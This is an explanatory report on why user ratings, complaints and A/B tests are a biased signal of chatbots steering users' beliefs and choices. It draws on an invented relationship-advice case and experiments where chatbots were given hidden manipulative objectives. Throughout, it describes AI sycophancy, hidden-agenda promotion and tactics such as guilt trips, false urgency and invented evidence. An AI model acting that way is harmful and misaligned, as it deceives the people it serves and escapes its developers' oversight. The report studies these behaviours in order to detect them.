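# User Feedback and Self-Reports as a Biased Signal of Chatbot Steering

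## What developers learn from users, and what counts as steering

People ask chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to fix code and draft emails, and also talk to them about illnesses, quarrels and whom to live with. These conversations are private, so the companies that develop the chatbots learn how they went largely from user feedback. User feedback here means everything users tell a developer about conversations: ratings, choices between two answers, complaints and public posts.

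User feedback works best on faults that users can see, such as code that fails to run. Steering is influence by a chatbot, intended or not, that moves a user's beliefs, values or choices in a way the user would not endorse if they understood it. A steered user may still be satisfied, so it is unclear how much developers can learn about steering from what users tell them.

### An invented conversation

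Mara has lived with her partner, Tom, for six years. One night, after a quarrel about money, she tells a chatbot that she does not know whether to stay with him. She mentions that Tom forgot her birthday and goes quiet when she is upset, but also that he nursed her through an operation last year. The chatbot replies warmly. It describes Tom's silences as withdrawal, then as a pattern, and by the tenth exchange as emotional neglect. Neither of them mentions the operation again. When Mara writes that perhaps she is being unfair, the chatbot answers that people in her position often blame themselves. She asks whether she should leave. The chatbot replies that she seems to know already, and offers to draft the message to Tom. She thanks it, clicks the thumbs-up and moves out that weekend.

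Mara may have been right to leave, but the conversation still counts as steering because of how she reached that decision. The chatbot had only her account of one bad evening, left out the fact that pointed the other way, and treated her doubt as further evidence against Tom. If she would object on seeing this laid out, the chatbot steered her, even if nobody at the company wanted the couple to separate.

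Mara is fictional, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in real conversations. For *Who's in Charge?*, they analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In some, Claude labelled third parties "toxic" or "narcissistic" and prescribed relationship decisions without asking users what they valued. It also wrote messages that users appeared to send word for word.

### Where steering differs from other influence

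*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that almost any AI system in contact with people influences them. Many such systems are useful for that reason, so influence alone cannot be the test. If the chatbot had asked Mara what she would miss about Tom, and she had then made up her mind in either direction, it would have influenced her, but she would have no complaint. Similarly, in the framework of Sharma and colleagues, the problem begins when a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not their own, or acts against their values. Neither a change in behaviour nor deference to an adviser is a problem in itself.

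Open persuasion is harder to separate from steering, partly because some writers use the word "persuasion" more broadly than others. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses it to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes rational persuasion as having transparent goals and leaving room for reflection, so that it succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. If Mara asks for the strongest case for leaving and gets it, labelled as such, that is open persuasion, however forceful it is and even if it hurts her. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) allows that rational persuasion can do harm even while it respects a person's autonomy, so a harmful outcome is not enough to establish steering.

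Philosophers commonly identify manipulation as influence that is hidden or that bypasses reason, but *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds fault with both criteria. Many researchers doubt that manipulation has to be hidden. People also accept testimony from credible sources without conscious reasoning, and nobody would call ordinary testimony manipulation. This report therefore calls the other kind of influence steering, and defines it by the verdict the user would give. Anthropic uses a similar test in its constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the model should behave, where deception means creating false beliefs that people "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* uses the word steering more narrowly, for influencing users "with an agenda", and nobody could point to an agenda in the case of Mara's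 chatbot.

This definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe what Mara would think if she understood the conversation. Her own later verdict isn't neutral either, since after the move she has a decision to defend. Sharma and colleagues have the same problem, because transcripts seldom reveal a person's real values. They therefore mainly rate a conversation's disempowerment potential, which is its potential to distort the user's view of reality, value judgments or actions. Looking for signs that the distortion took effect is secondary.

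Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It describes the chatbot's behavior, whereas steering describes the effect on the user. If Mara had already decided to leave, a chatbot that cheered her on would have been sycophantic but might have changed nothing. A chatbot can also steer without flattery, by wearing down a user who wanted to stay. Mara's chatbot was sycophantic and also steered her, because its validation turned a passing doubt into a decision.

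### The channels and what each can carry

The simplest form of feedback is the thumbs rating, an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer or conversation. Developers also run A/B tests, in which some users get a new model version and others the old one, and compare ratings and usage between the groups. Usage is behaviour rather than feedback, but developers consider the two together.

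| Channel | Who starts it | When it comes | What it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating | The user | Usually moments after an answer | Good or bad, sometimes with a category or comment |
| Side-by-side choice | The developer, by showing two answers | During the conversation | Which of two answers the user likes better |
| Usage patterns in an A/B test | The developer, by recording behaviour | Over the days or weeks of the trial | Whether people come back and how much they use the chatbot, but not why |
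| Support complaint | The user | Usually after something has gone wrong | A full account in the user's own words |
| Public post | The user, or a friend or relative | At any time | A full account, often with screenshots, for other people to read |
| Complaint to an authority, such as a consumer-protection agency | The user, a relative or an organisation | Often long after the conversation | An allegation of harm, in terms the authority can act on |

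Quick feedback channels convey very little information, and those with room for Mara's story take effort when she has other things to do. A comment box under the answer also has room for it, but the box appears at midnight, when she is grateful for the answer.

The design of these forms also affects what users think the forms are for. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 early ChatGPT users in May 2023. About 76% had used the thumbs and 29% had written open comments. The 152 who had written comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their particular use or report a bug. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. About 80% of all respondents did not report sharing feedback anywhere outside ChatGPT. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited partly through their own social media and AI forums and do not claim that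 the sample represents ChatGPT's users. If anything, these respondents were probably keener than most users to give feedback.

### How few conversations get a rating

Published figures on the share of conversations that users rate are scarce, and they come from different products. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied an internal coding assistant at Google over nine weeks in 2025. The 372 developers in the study held about 6,300 conversations and rated about 120 of them, or 2%. They rated about 200 answers to some 36,000 prompts, or 0.6%. *From Metrics to Meaning*, a paper on an Amazon chatbot, puts the share at roughly 3% of questions. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports a much higher figure for BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot from Meta, where 19% of conversations contained at least one thumbs reaction.

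Part of that gap reflects the length of the conversations. BlenderBot conversations averaged about 23 messages, counting both sides, against roughly 11 at Google, so each one gave users more chances to click. Users reacted to under 5% of the bot's individual messages. The public also knew BlenderBot was an experiment, which may have made people more willing to grade it. None of the three systems is like the mass-market assistants that people now consult about their relationships, and the feedback rate for those could differ.

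Even a low feedback rate yields a lot of data. Sharma and colleagues conservatively assume a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At Google's 2% rate, it would collect ratings on two million of them daily. Sampling error is negligible at that size, but a larger sample does not reduce self-selection bias, which arises when people who choose to give feedback differ from those who do not.

The comments users volunteer in chat are also skewed toward complaints. Nam and colleagues scored the tone of developers' messages and found about 7% negative and 1% positive. They suggest that users often have to explain what was wrong with an answer to get a better one, but gain nothing by praising a good one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that positive remarks make up 1.25% of user messages, because users often end the conversation once they are satisfied. Mara, who wrote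 a thank-you and clicked a thumb icon, left more feedback than most satisfied users do.

### Three uses of the same data

Developers use feedback to monitor deployed models. The Amazon team, for example, tracks thumbs ratings from month to month and treats a thumbs-up as a sign of satisfaction. A natural summary of these ratings is the positivity rate, the share that are thumbs-up.

Developers also use user feedback to decide whether to launch a new version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), after its other checks the company gives a candidate ChatGPT model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons, and their usage patterns.

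The third use is training. A language model learns first from a large body of text, then from examples of good answers, and then through reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer gets a score, called the reward signal. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score usually combines several measures, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weight on each measure shapes how the finished model behaves.

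People cannot score every answer a chatbot gives during training, so developers often train a second model, called the preference model, to predict which answers people prefer. It learns from records of people's past choices, and its predictions then serve as a reward signal for the chatbot. OpenAI confirms in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to shape its models, including a GPT-4o update of April 2025 that it withdrew within days because it was too flattering.

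Training on feedback can improve a model when users recognise its faults. Cooper and Zafiroglu recount that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, together with other labelled data, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts than GPT-3.5. When users cannot recognise a fault, using their feedback in three ways gives no extra protection, because all three rely on the same judgement and their agreement is not independent evidence. Mara's thumbs-up raises the positivity rate on the dashboard, counts in favour of the new version if she was in an A/B test, and, as training data, nudges the next model towards answers like the one she got.

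### Why developers do not simply read the conversations

Developers have too many conversations to read most of them, and privacy restricts their access to the rest. Researchers studied how people use ChatGPT from a sample of about 1.1 million conversations without seeing any message content, according to Harvard Business School's AI Institute. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, had language models classify and summarise conversations, and privacy rules limited the analysis to one transcript at a time.

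That last restriction matters a good deal for steering. Mara's transcript ends with a thank-you. It does not include her move or any regret she feels in the spring, and if she mentions Tom to the chatbot months later, that will be in a separate transcript, which the analyst may not connect to the first. Users volunteer ratings, by contrast, and each rating is already attached to the answer it is about. Ratings are also easy to count, and collecting them raises fewer objections than reading someone's account of their relationship.

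### The path from a steered user to the developer

Before a developer can learn of steering from the person it happened to, that person has to notice it, blame the chatbot for it and decide to report it, and the developer then has to read the report correctly. The share of cases that get through is a product:

share understood = P(notices) × P(blames the chatbot, having noticed) × P(reports, having blamed it) × P(developer reads it correctly, given a report)

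Suppose that of 1,000 steered users, 200 notice, 100 of those blame the chatbot, and 10 of those write to the company. The reporting rate is then 1%, and if the developer understands half of the reports, it knows of five cases. When code fails to run, nearly every user notices and blames the chatbot, so the number of reports depends mainly on whether users bother to write.

Mara could drop out at any point. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as most dangerous when its targets do not fully realise how or why their judgment is being shaped. A person in that position has nothing to report. If Mara comes to regret leaving, she may blame the quarrel or her own temper. If she suspects the chatbot, she may still see no point in going back to tell it, which Sharma and colleagues give as one reason their own counts of harm are probably too low.

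Suppose Mara does write something, such as "bad relationship advice". An employee could reasonably file that under answer quality, along with complaints about failed recipes. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the rating alone does not show what. Her thumbs-up from the night itself is also still in the data. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that ChatGPT's interface did not let users change a rating after submitting it, so Mara would remain on record as a satisfied user even if she had changed her mind.

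## Why steered users often do not notice

To notice that she had been steered, Mara would have to realise that her view of Tom had changed, connect the change to the conversation, and see that the chatbot had given her a slanted picture. Psychologists showed long before chatbots existed that people can miss changes in their own opinions and mistake the cause. More recent experiments test whether people can tell that a chatbot's advice is slanted.

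### Forgetting the earlier view

People can tell that they have changed their minds only if they remember what they used to think. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell tested this memory in a 1970 experiment, which Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review of how well people explain their own thinking. Participants wrote an essay against their own opinion, a task that usually moves people towards the position they argue for if they believe they chose freely to write it. Bem and McConnell then asked participants to recall their opinions from a week earlier, which the researchers had on record. A control group remembered accurately, but participants whose attitudes had shifted reported that they had always held their current view.

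A 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, also in Nisbett and Wilson's review, is closer to the chatbot case because the persuasion happened in conversation. The researchers recorded high-school students' opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children to racially integrate schools. One to two weeks later, groups of three like-minded students discussed busing with a fourth student, who secretly worked for the researchers and argued against the group's view with prepared points. Opponents of busing softened their views sharply, and most supporters turned against it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answers and warned that they would check. The original supporters remembered having opposed busing, and on average they remembered stronger opposition than the original opponents did.

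None of the students reported that the discussion had changed their view. Most said it had made them more aware of the issues or had supported what they already thought. A chatbot user who felt that way would have no reason to complain and could sincerely click the thumbs-up.

Mara's case differs in one respect, since she can hardly overlook that she has moved out. But she may misremember how undecided she was. If by spring she recalls having been close to leaving before she opened the chat, she sees no change that the chatbot could have caused. It is uncertain how far the result for a school policy applies to a partner of six years, because Mara has many more memories of the relationship to check herself against.

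### Misjudging the cause

A user who does remember changing her mind still has to trace the change to the chatbot. Nisbett and Wilson collected evidence that people are bad at this. In a 1966 experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, participants took electric shocks of rising strength. Some had first swallowed a placebo and been told it would cause palpitations, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, symptoms that people commonly report when they receive shocks. Participants who could attribute the symptoms to the pill tolerated four times as much current as those who could not.

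When the researchers asked participants why they had taken so much electric shock, a typical participant guessed that building radios as a boy had got him used to it. Only 3 of 12 said they had connected their symptoms with the pill. Even after hearing the researchers' explanation, participants typically said it probably applied to many people, but not to them.

People can also credit the wrong influence. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most soon thought of making a pendulum. When questioned persistently, slightly less than a third mentioned his hint. Some participants had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had already established was no help. All of them said that the twirled weight had helped them and that the swinging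 cord had not.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their judgments by picking a cause that seems likely, based on general ideas about what influences people, rather than by observing the real cause directly. Their explanations are therefore right only when the real cause is prominent and plausible.

A long conversation with a chatbot is easy to remember, but this one moved Mara partly by leaving out how Tom cared for her after her operation, and an omission leaves her little to remember. She also has a more plausible explanation, because Tom really did forget her birthday. If a friend asks why she left, she can give a true list of Tom's failings without thinking of the chatbot. She is therefore less likely to blame the chatbot, even if she knows her view has changed, and this makes the developer less likely to learn that she was steered.

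Psychologists disagree about how far to take Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion. Hurlburt (1990), in *The debate over the validity of verbal reports*, treats their dispute with Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of how polarised the field was about introspection. Some of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence was informal, such as unpublished interviews and letters from colleagues. A critic could also object that the researchers' theory of what went on in participants' heads may be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson answer with a weaker claim, which is all that matters for user feedback. They argue that, whatever the mental process, something the researchers did must have caused the difference between the groups, and participants left it out of their accounts.

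In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call the legacy of *Telling More Than We Can Know* mixed, because researchers cited it constantly but no research programme was continuing its work. The same group had reported in 2005 that people will defend choices they did not make. If a steered user did this, her feedback would be worse for the developer than none, because she would give reasons in favour of the choice.

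### Content with a manipulative adviser

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, measured both how a chatbot affected people's choices and what those people thought of it. In their randomised trial, 233 participants each worked through three imagined situations with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the adviser. Half dealt with purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online shop for clothes), and the others dealt with emotional trouble (low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work).

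The researchers designed four options for each situation, one to suit the person described and three to do harm. One harmful purchase had a low initial price but subscription fees that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget, and one harmful way of coping was to take all the blame. Participants rated the options out of ten before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the adviser. The neutral agent had instructions to give unbiased help. The manipulative agent had a hidden objective that awarded it 100 points if the participant came to prefer one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The strategy-enhanced agent had the same objective and a list of manipulation tactics, such as guilt trips, false urgency and invented evidence.

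| Topic | Agent | Shifts to a harmful option | Found the agent helpful | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Purchases | Manipulative | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Purchases | Strategy-enhanced | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional trouble | Neutral | 12.8% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional trouble | Manipulative | 42.3% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
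| Emotional trouble | Strategy-enhanced | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

The shifts are percentages of all the situations participants worked through, and they include moves from one harmful option to another. (The table uses figures from the paper's results, while its abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the neutral and manipulative agents on purchases.) Participants made some harmful shifts even with the neutral agent, so the effect of manipulation is the difference between the agents, about 30 percentage points for both topics. Manipulation also made participants less likely to move towards the good option. On purchases, they did so in 31.7% of cases with the neutral agent, but in only about 5% with either of the others.

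Sabour and colleagues describe the manipulative agents as "comparable" in helpfulness to the neutral one, and infer that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. Their own statistics for purchases do not support the claim of comparable helpfulness. The reported percentages work out to 1 of 40 participants finding the neutral agent unhelpful, against 5 of 38 for the manipulative agent and 8 of 38 for the strategy-enhanced one. The overall difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04), as is the difference between the neutral and strategy-enhanced agents (p = 0.03). The smaller difference between the neutral and manipulative agents could be due to chance.

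For emotional trouble, no difference in helpfulness is significant, but with about 40 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real drop of ten points. "Comparable" fits one of these comparisons well, the one between the neutral and manipulative agents. Harmful shifts more than tripled with the manipulative agent, while the share of participants who found the agent helpful fell by less than one point. Participants also rated the manipulative agent slightly higher for soundness and informativeness, although those differences could also be due to chance.

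A developer who knew only that 79% of users called a shopping adviser helpful would have no cause for alarm. A large A/B test would show that this rating was almost 19 points below the neutral agent's. But for the manipulative agent on emotional trouble, the closest match to Mara's conversation, even that comparison would have shown almost no difference.

The remarks about hidden motives came from an open question about participants' overall impressions. Nobody asked whether the agent had an agenda, so some participants may have suspected one without writing it down. The comment box under a chatbot's answer has the same limitation. Participants who met the strategy-enhanced agent made such remarks more often than those who met the manipulative agent, although their choices did not shift more. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, users' comments would mainly reveal obvious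 tactics and miss subtler ones that work equally well.

The participants had none of their own money or friendships at stake, and the researchers excluded people with physical or mental illness. Real stakes might make people more careful with a purchase but less careful in a quarrel with a partner, since an upset user who badly wants an answer will find it hard to examine.

### When researchers ask directly

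People may not volunteer a suspicion that they were steered, so asking them directly should reveal more suspicions. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the titles as "sponsored". Some participants used a search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. Others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five frontier models and handled the sponsored books in one of four ways. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had perceived any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

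| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that actively promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Promoting chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Promoting chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

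Participants failed to identify sponsored books mainly because most never became suspicious. Only 22.3% of those who used the actively promoting chatbot reported any bias, and 14.6% did so when the chatbot hid its intent. Among those who reported bias, detection accuracy, the share of the books they named that really were sponsored, was 80.1% for open promotion and 68.0% for hidden promotion. Accuracy across all participants also depends on how many became suspicious, because anyone who saw no bias scores zero.

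If 1,000 of a company's customers used the promoting chatbot, about 612 would choose a sponsored book, compared with about 224 if they used the search page. The promotion would therefore change roughly 388 choices. If those 388 people notice bias as often as everyone else, about 87 would suspect it and 301 would not. The number who suspect bias could be lower, because some participants who noticed the promotion may have avoided sponsored books.

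Salvi and colleagues also came unusually close to testing whether people endorse an influence once they understand it. They offered each participant a dollar in place of the book, then revealed which books were sponsored and made the offer again. Before the disclosure, 30% to 39% of participants in each group kept their book. Afterwards, that share fell by about five points in the groups that had talked to a promoting chatbot and by about one point in the search group, where the drop could be due to chance.

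Most people who had kept a book still wanted it, so much of this influence may not have been steering in the strict sense. But some may have been willing to give up a dollar to avoid admitting a mistake, and participants who had already taken the money could not show regret about the book.

An earlier experiment found much more suspicion. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), participants made a hypothetical choice between two products with help from a GPT-4 shopping assistant, which was instructed to push one product subtly and without lying. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had pushed the other product. Despite the paper's title, 61% noticed the attempt.

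Part of the gap between 61% and 22% probably comes from the task. With only two products, an assistant that keeps returning to one of them is easy to notice, whereas a reader in a large catalogue never sees most of the books the chatbot passed over. The question may also contribute, because Werner and colleagues asked whether the assistant had tried to influence the choice, and some people might say yes of any shopping assistant. Their main comparison is between people steered in opposite directions, so it can't be used to estimate and subtract the share who would say yes without being steered.

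### When users have to speak up themselves

Developers rarely ask users whether a chatbot seemed biased, and instead provide a button for reporting it. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement in *AI Watchdog* with 150 people in the United States, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 messages followed instructions to use a "dark pattern", the designers' term for a trick that steers users against their interests. Five kinds appeared twice each: sycophancy, brand bias, claims to human feelings or memories, slipping in topics that nobody had raised, and harmful suggestions. Participants could flag any message at any time by clicking an icon.

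Of the 150 participants, 120 (80%) flagged none of the manipulative messages. Participants flagged 4.0% of the sycophantic messages, or about 12 of 300, and accepted the suggestion that came with the flattery 77.0% of the time.

The 77.0% cannot show how well flattery steers people without a baseline. Each sycophantic message paired a compliment with one suggestion, which the participant could accept or decline. Somebody planning a week in Paris will accept most reasonable suggestions, with or without a compliment. Participants also made choices after neutral messages, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues do not report how often they accepted those. They do mention a national trial with 6,474 people, by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships, so 77.0% could be an ordinary acceptance rate.

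Comparisons between the five kinds are shaky for a similar reason. Compliance was lowest for brand bias, at 29.3%, but in that case participants chose between two named alternatives instead of accepting or declining.

The low flagging rate is also an imperfect measure of noticing, because a flag requires a participant to notice something, to know what the icon is for and to bother to click. Poonsiriwong and colleagues divided participants into five groups of 30, and the differences between the groups help to separate these explanations:

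| Group | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the five dark patterns beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a dark pattern | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warnings during the chat that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warnings during the chat that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Participants without a briefing may not have known what to flag. But those who had just read definitions of all five patterns still left about nine in ten manipulative messages unflagged, so not knowing the patterns explains only part of the missing flags. In the groups with warnings, an animated dog next to the chat barked when a separate model detected a dark pattern, and a message named the suspected type. These participants still almost never used the flag, though some may have seen no point in reporting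 what the system had already caught. The effort of flagging, or indifference, must account for some of the missing flags, and the same is probably true of missing thumbs-down ratings.

Only the dismissible warnings clearly reduced how often people followed the chatbot, by 18 percentage points. In the clearest example, participants chose between two real hotels, and the chatbot spoke warmly of the one with the worse Google rating and the higher price. Half of the participants without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got dismissible warnings. Warnings that required a written reply did not significantly reduce how often people followed the chatbot, but the two kinds of warning also did not differ significantly from each other. The effect of the briefings fell just short of significance, and a larger trial could settle whether they work.

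The missing baseline limits this result too. The dog also barked at about four messages per participant that the script had marked as neutral, and the warnings may have made people reluctant to accept any suggestion. The hotel choice is better evidence of discernment, since participants could check the ratings and prices themselves.

Neither the flags nor participants' later accounts reflected the change in behaviour. Participants afterwards rated how present dark patterns had been on a scale from one to seven. The group with dismissible warnings averaged 3.1 and the group without help averaged 3.5, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer who judged these warnings by user reports alone would have concluded that they had no effect.

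### Where noticing is more common

People seem to notice steering more often when money is involved. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, 28.9% of those who got purchase advice from the strategy-enhanced agent remarked on a possible hidden motive, compared with 9.7% of those who got emotional advice from it. Nisbett and Wilson's account offers an explanation, which is that people recognise an influence when it seems plausible. People know that shops want to sell things, so they can easily explain pushy advice as a sales pitch. Few people would think of a reason for a chatbot to steer them towards blaming themselves after criticism at work.

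There was no motive behind the steering in Mara's case. In all four chatbot experiments, researchers had told the chatbot to push people or use particular tricks, and most of the experiments then looked for signs that participants had detected an agenda or bias. A user like Mara who asks herself whether her chatbot is trying to sell her something or serve someone else's interests will correctly answer no, and may go on trusting its advice. Unintended steering may therefore be harder to notice than the deliberate steering in these experiments, although none of them tested this.

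In Salvi and colleagues' study, labels and advance warning roughly doubled detection accuracy, from 17.9% to 35.1%. Participants had read that the chatbot would promote some books and could see which ones, so it is surprising that the figure did not rise further. The researchers suggest that people may not have counted a labelled promotion as chatbot bias. If so, some participants knew about the influence but did not consider it a fault, and such people would not report it either.

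### Noticing without resisting

Noticing the steering does not fully protect people from it. In the experiment by Werner and colleagues, the push had a stronger effect on participants who missed it, but it also significantly changed the choices of those who noticed. With the labels and the warning in place, 55.5% of Salvi and colleagues' participants still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% without them. Some of these participants may have liked the book, and a reader who knows about a promotion and wants the book anyway has no complaint, but that is harder to say of people who pay more for a worse hotel.

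In the AI Watchdog experiment, people who were better at spotting manipulation were not clearly better at resisting it. Participants who did well on a test of telling real news from false flagged somewhat more messages (a correlation of 0.19), but their scores did not correlate significantly with how often they followed the chatbot. Participants who trusted AI more both followed the steered suggestions more often (0.22) and reported less awareness of dark patterns (−0.33).

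These correlations are modest, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured trust only after the conversations, so trust could have made the chat more pleasant or a pleasant chat could have raised trust. If the pattern holds in ordinary use, however, reports of steering will come disproportionately from sceptical users, and developers will hear least from the people who follow their chatbots most readily.

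## Who complains, who posts in public and who stays silent

Suppose Mara rereads the conversation in May, sees that the chatbot never mentioned Tom's care for her after the operation, and starts to suspect that it pushed her towards leaving. She could write to the company, complain to an authority, post the conversation online, tell a friend or do nothing. Nobody has good figures on how often steered users do each of these. Researchers have figures for consumer fraud, whose victims also regret a decision that somebody else influenced. Those figures give a rough idea of how many cases a developer never hears about.

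### Reasons to say nothing

Mara may blame herself, because she typed the questions and made the decision. *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (2019), by Devesh Raval, an economist at the US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sets out the steps between a fraud and a complaint. Raval notes that victims of pyramid schemes may likewise blame their losses on their own lack of ability, even though the scheme's structure meant that almost everyone would lose.

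Mara also has no way to check the advice, because she will never see how the spring would have gone if she had stayed with Tom. Economists use the term "credence goods" for things whose quality a buyer cannot judge. Raval's examples include psychic readings and herbal supplements for pain, since the pain may have faded without them.

Shame keeps some people quiet. In interviews that The Conversation describes, victims of online fraud held back from seeking help because they felt ashamed, feared how others would react and did not know where to turn. According to AARP and the FINRA Investor Education Foundation's *Blame and Shame in the Context of Financial Fraud* (2022), victims feel more ashamed when other people blame them.

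Survey figures on shame are lower than these accounts suggest. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that victims felt shame, embarrassment or self-blame in only 13% of fraud incidents in England and Wales in the year to March 2025. But in 79% of all incidents the victim had no contact with the fraudster, and few people are ashamed that a stranger misused their bank card. Mara would have to admit that a chatbot talked her out of a six-year relationship, which is much more embarrassing.

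If she has kept talking to the chatbot since the move, she may also be attached to it. Complaining would then mean accusing something that comforts her most evenings, and the company might change the chatbot in response.

Another obstacle is that people often report late when a harm is hard to talk about. A fifth of the sexual offences that police in England and Wales recorded in the same year had happened more than a year earlier, according to the Office for National Statistics. By the time Mara is ready to write, the company may have replaced the model she used, and an employee could treat her complaint as a problem already solved.

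Even then, Mara needs a way to report it. A form with categories such as "inaccurate", "offensive" or "dangerous" suits a single bad answer. None of the messages she received clearly fit these categories, because the problem was the combined effect of ten of them.

### Leaving without a word

Unhappy customers can stop buying, which the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) called exit, or complain in the hope of a change, which he called voice. Exit is usually less work. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) cites research showing that eBay buyers typically do not post negative reviews and that Airbnb guests under-report bad stays. Researchers could reduce this under-reporting on Airbnb by paying guests to review or by having guests and hosts review each other simultaneously, so the silence depends partly on how a company asks for reviews.

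Raval also describes a study of tweets to US airlines, which found more complaints in markets with less competition. Passengers with few alternatives have more reason to try to improve the airline they use. Chatbot users can switch to a rival in a minute, which favours leaving over complaining, unless they value their history with the old chatbot.

When Mara stops using the chatbot, the developer sees an inactive account, which looks the same as the account of a student who has finished a thesis. Departures show up in usage figures if enough people leave, but users who were steered and remain content don't leave.

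### How many fraud victims report it

Most researchers measure fraud reporting by asking a sample of the public about their experiences. Raval instead used companies' own customer records from nine FTC cases. He counted every customer in the records as a victim and compared that number with the complaints about each company in Consumer Sentinel, a database that collects complaints from government agencies and organizations such as the Better Business Bureaus.

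*To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) combines three FTC surveys from 2005 to 2017. The other main survey sources are *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) and the ONS.

| Study | Whom it counts as victims | Told the company | Told the police or another outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson | People who described a fraud in a survey | 30% | 4.8% (government agency or Better Business Bureau) |
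| Morgan | People who described a fraud and had not simply got their money back | 42% | 14% (police), 12% (state or local agency), 10% (federal agency) |
| ONS | Fraud incidents described in a survey | Not covered | About 12% (police or the national fraud line) |
| Raval, five cases with average losses of about $30 to $110 | Everyone in the customer records | Not covered | 0.04% to 0.7% |
| Raval, four cases with average losses of about $500 or more | Everyone in the customer records | Not covered | 3% to 14% |

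Morgan's figures for agencies are higher than Anderson's, probably in part because she left out many people who had got a refund and so had less to complain about. She also did not ask every victim about every agency.

The surveys' complaint rates apply mainly to victims who noticed the scam, so they leave out the obstacle that matters most for steering, which is failing to notice. Morgan's interviewers asked whether people had paid for something that turned out to be a scam, and a person who never found out would answer no. Raval's customer records include such people, and his complaint rates for small losses are far lower. In the largest case, about 12.3 million victims produced 4,271 complaints, or roughly one for every 2,900 victims.

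The amount of money lost also affects who complains. Raval argues that people who lost thousands of dollars almost certainly knew about it and had good reason to find out where to complain. In Morgan's data, victims who went to the police had lost $3,440 on average, compared with $700 for those who did not. The difference between Raval's large and small cases therefore reflects both whether victims noticed the loss and how motivated they were to report it, and his data cannot fully separate the two. His highest reporting rate is about 400 times his lowest, so a developer cannot apply one typical fraud reporting rate to steering.

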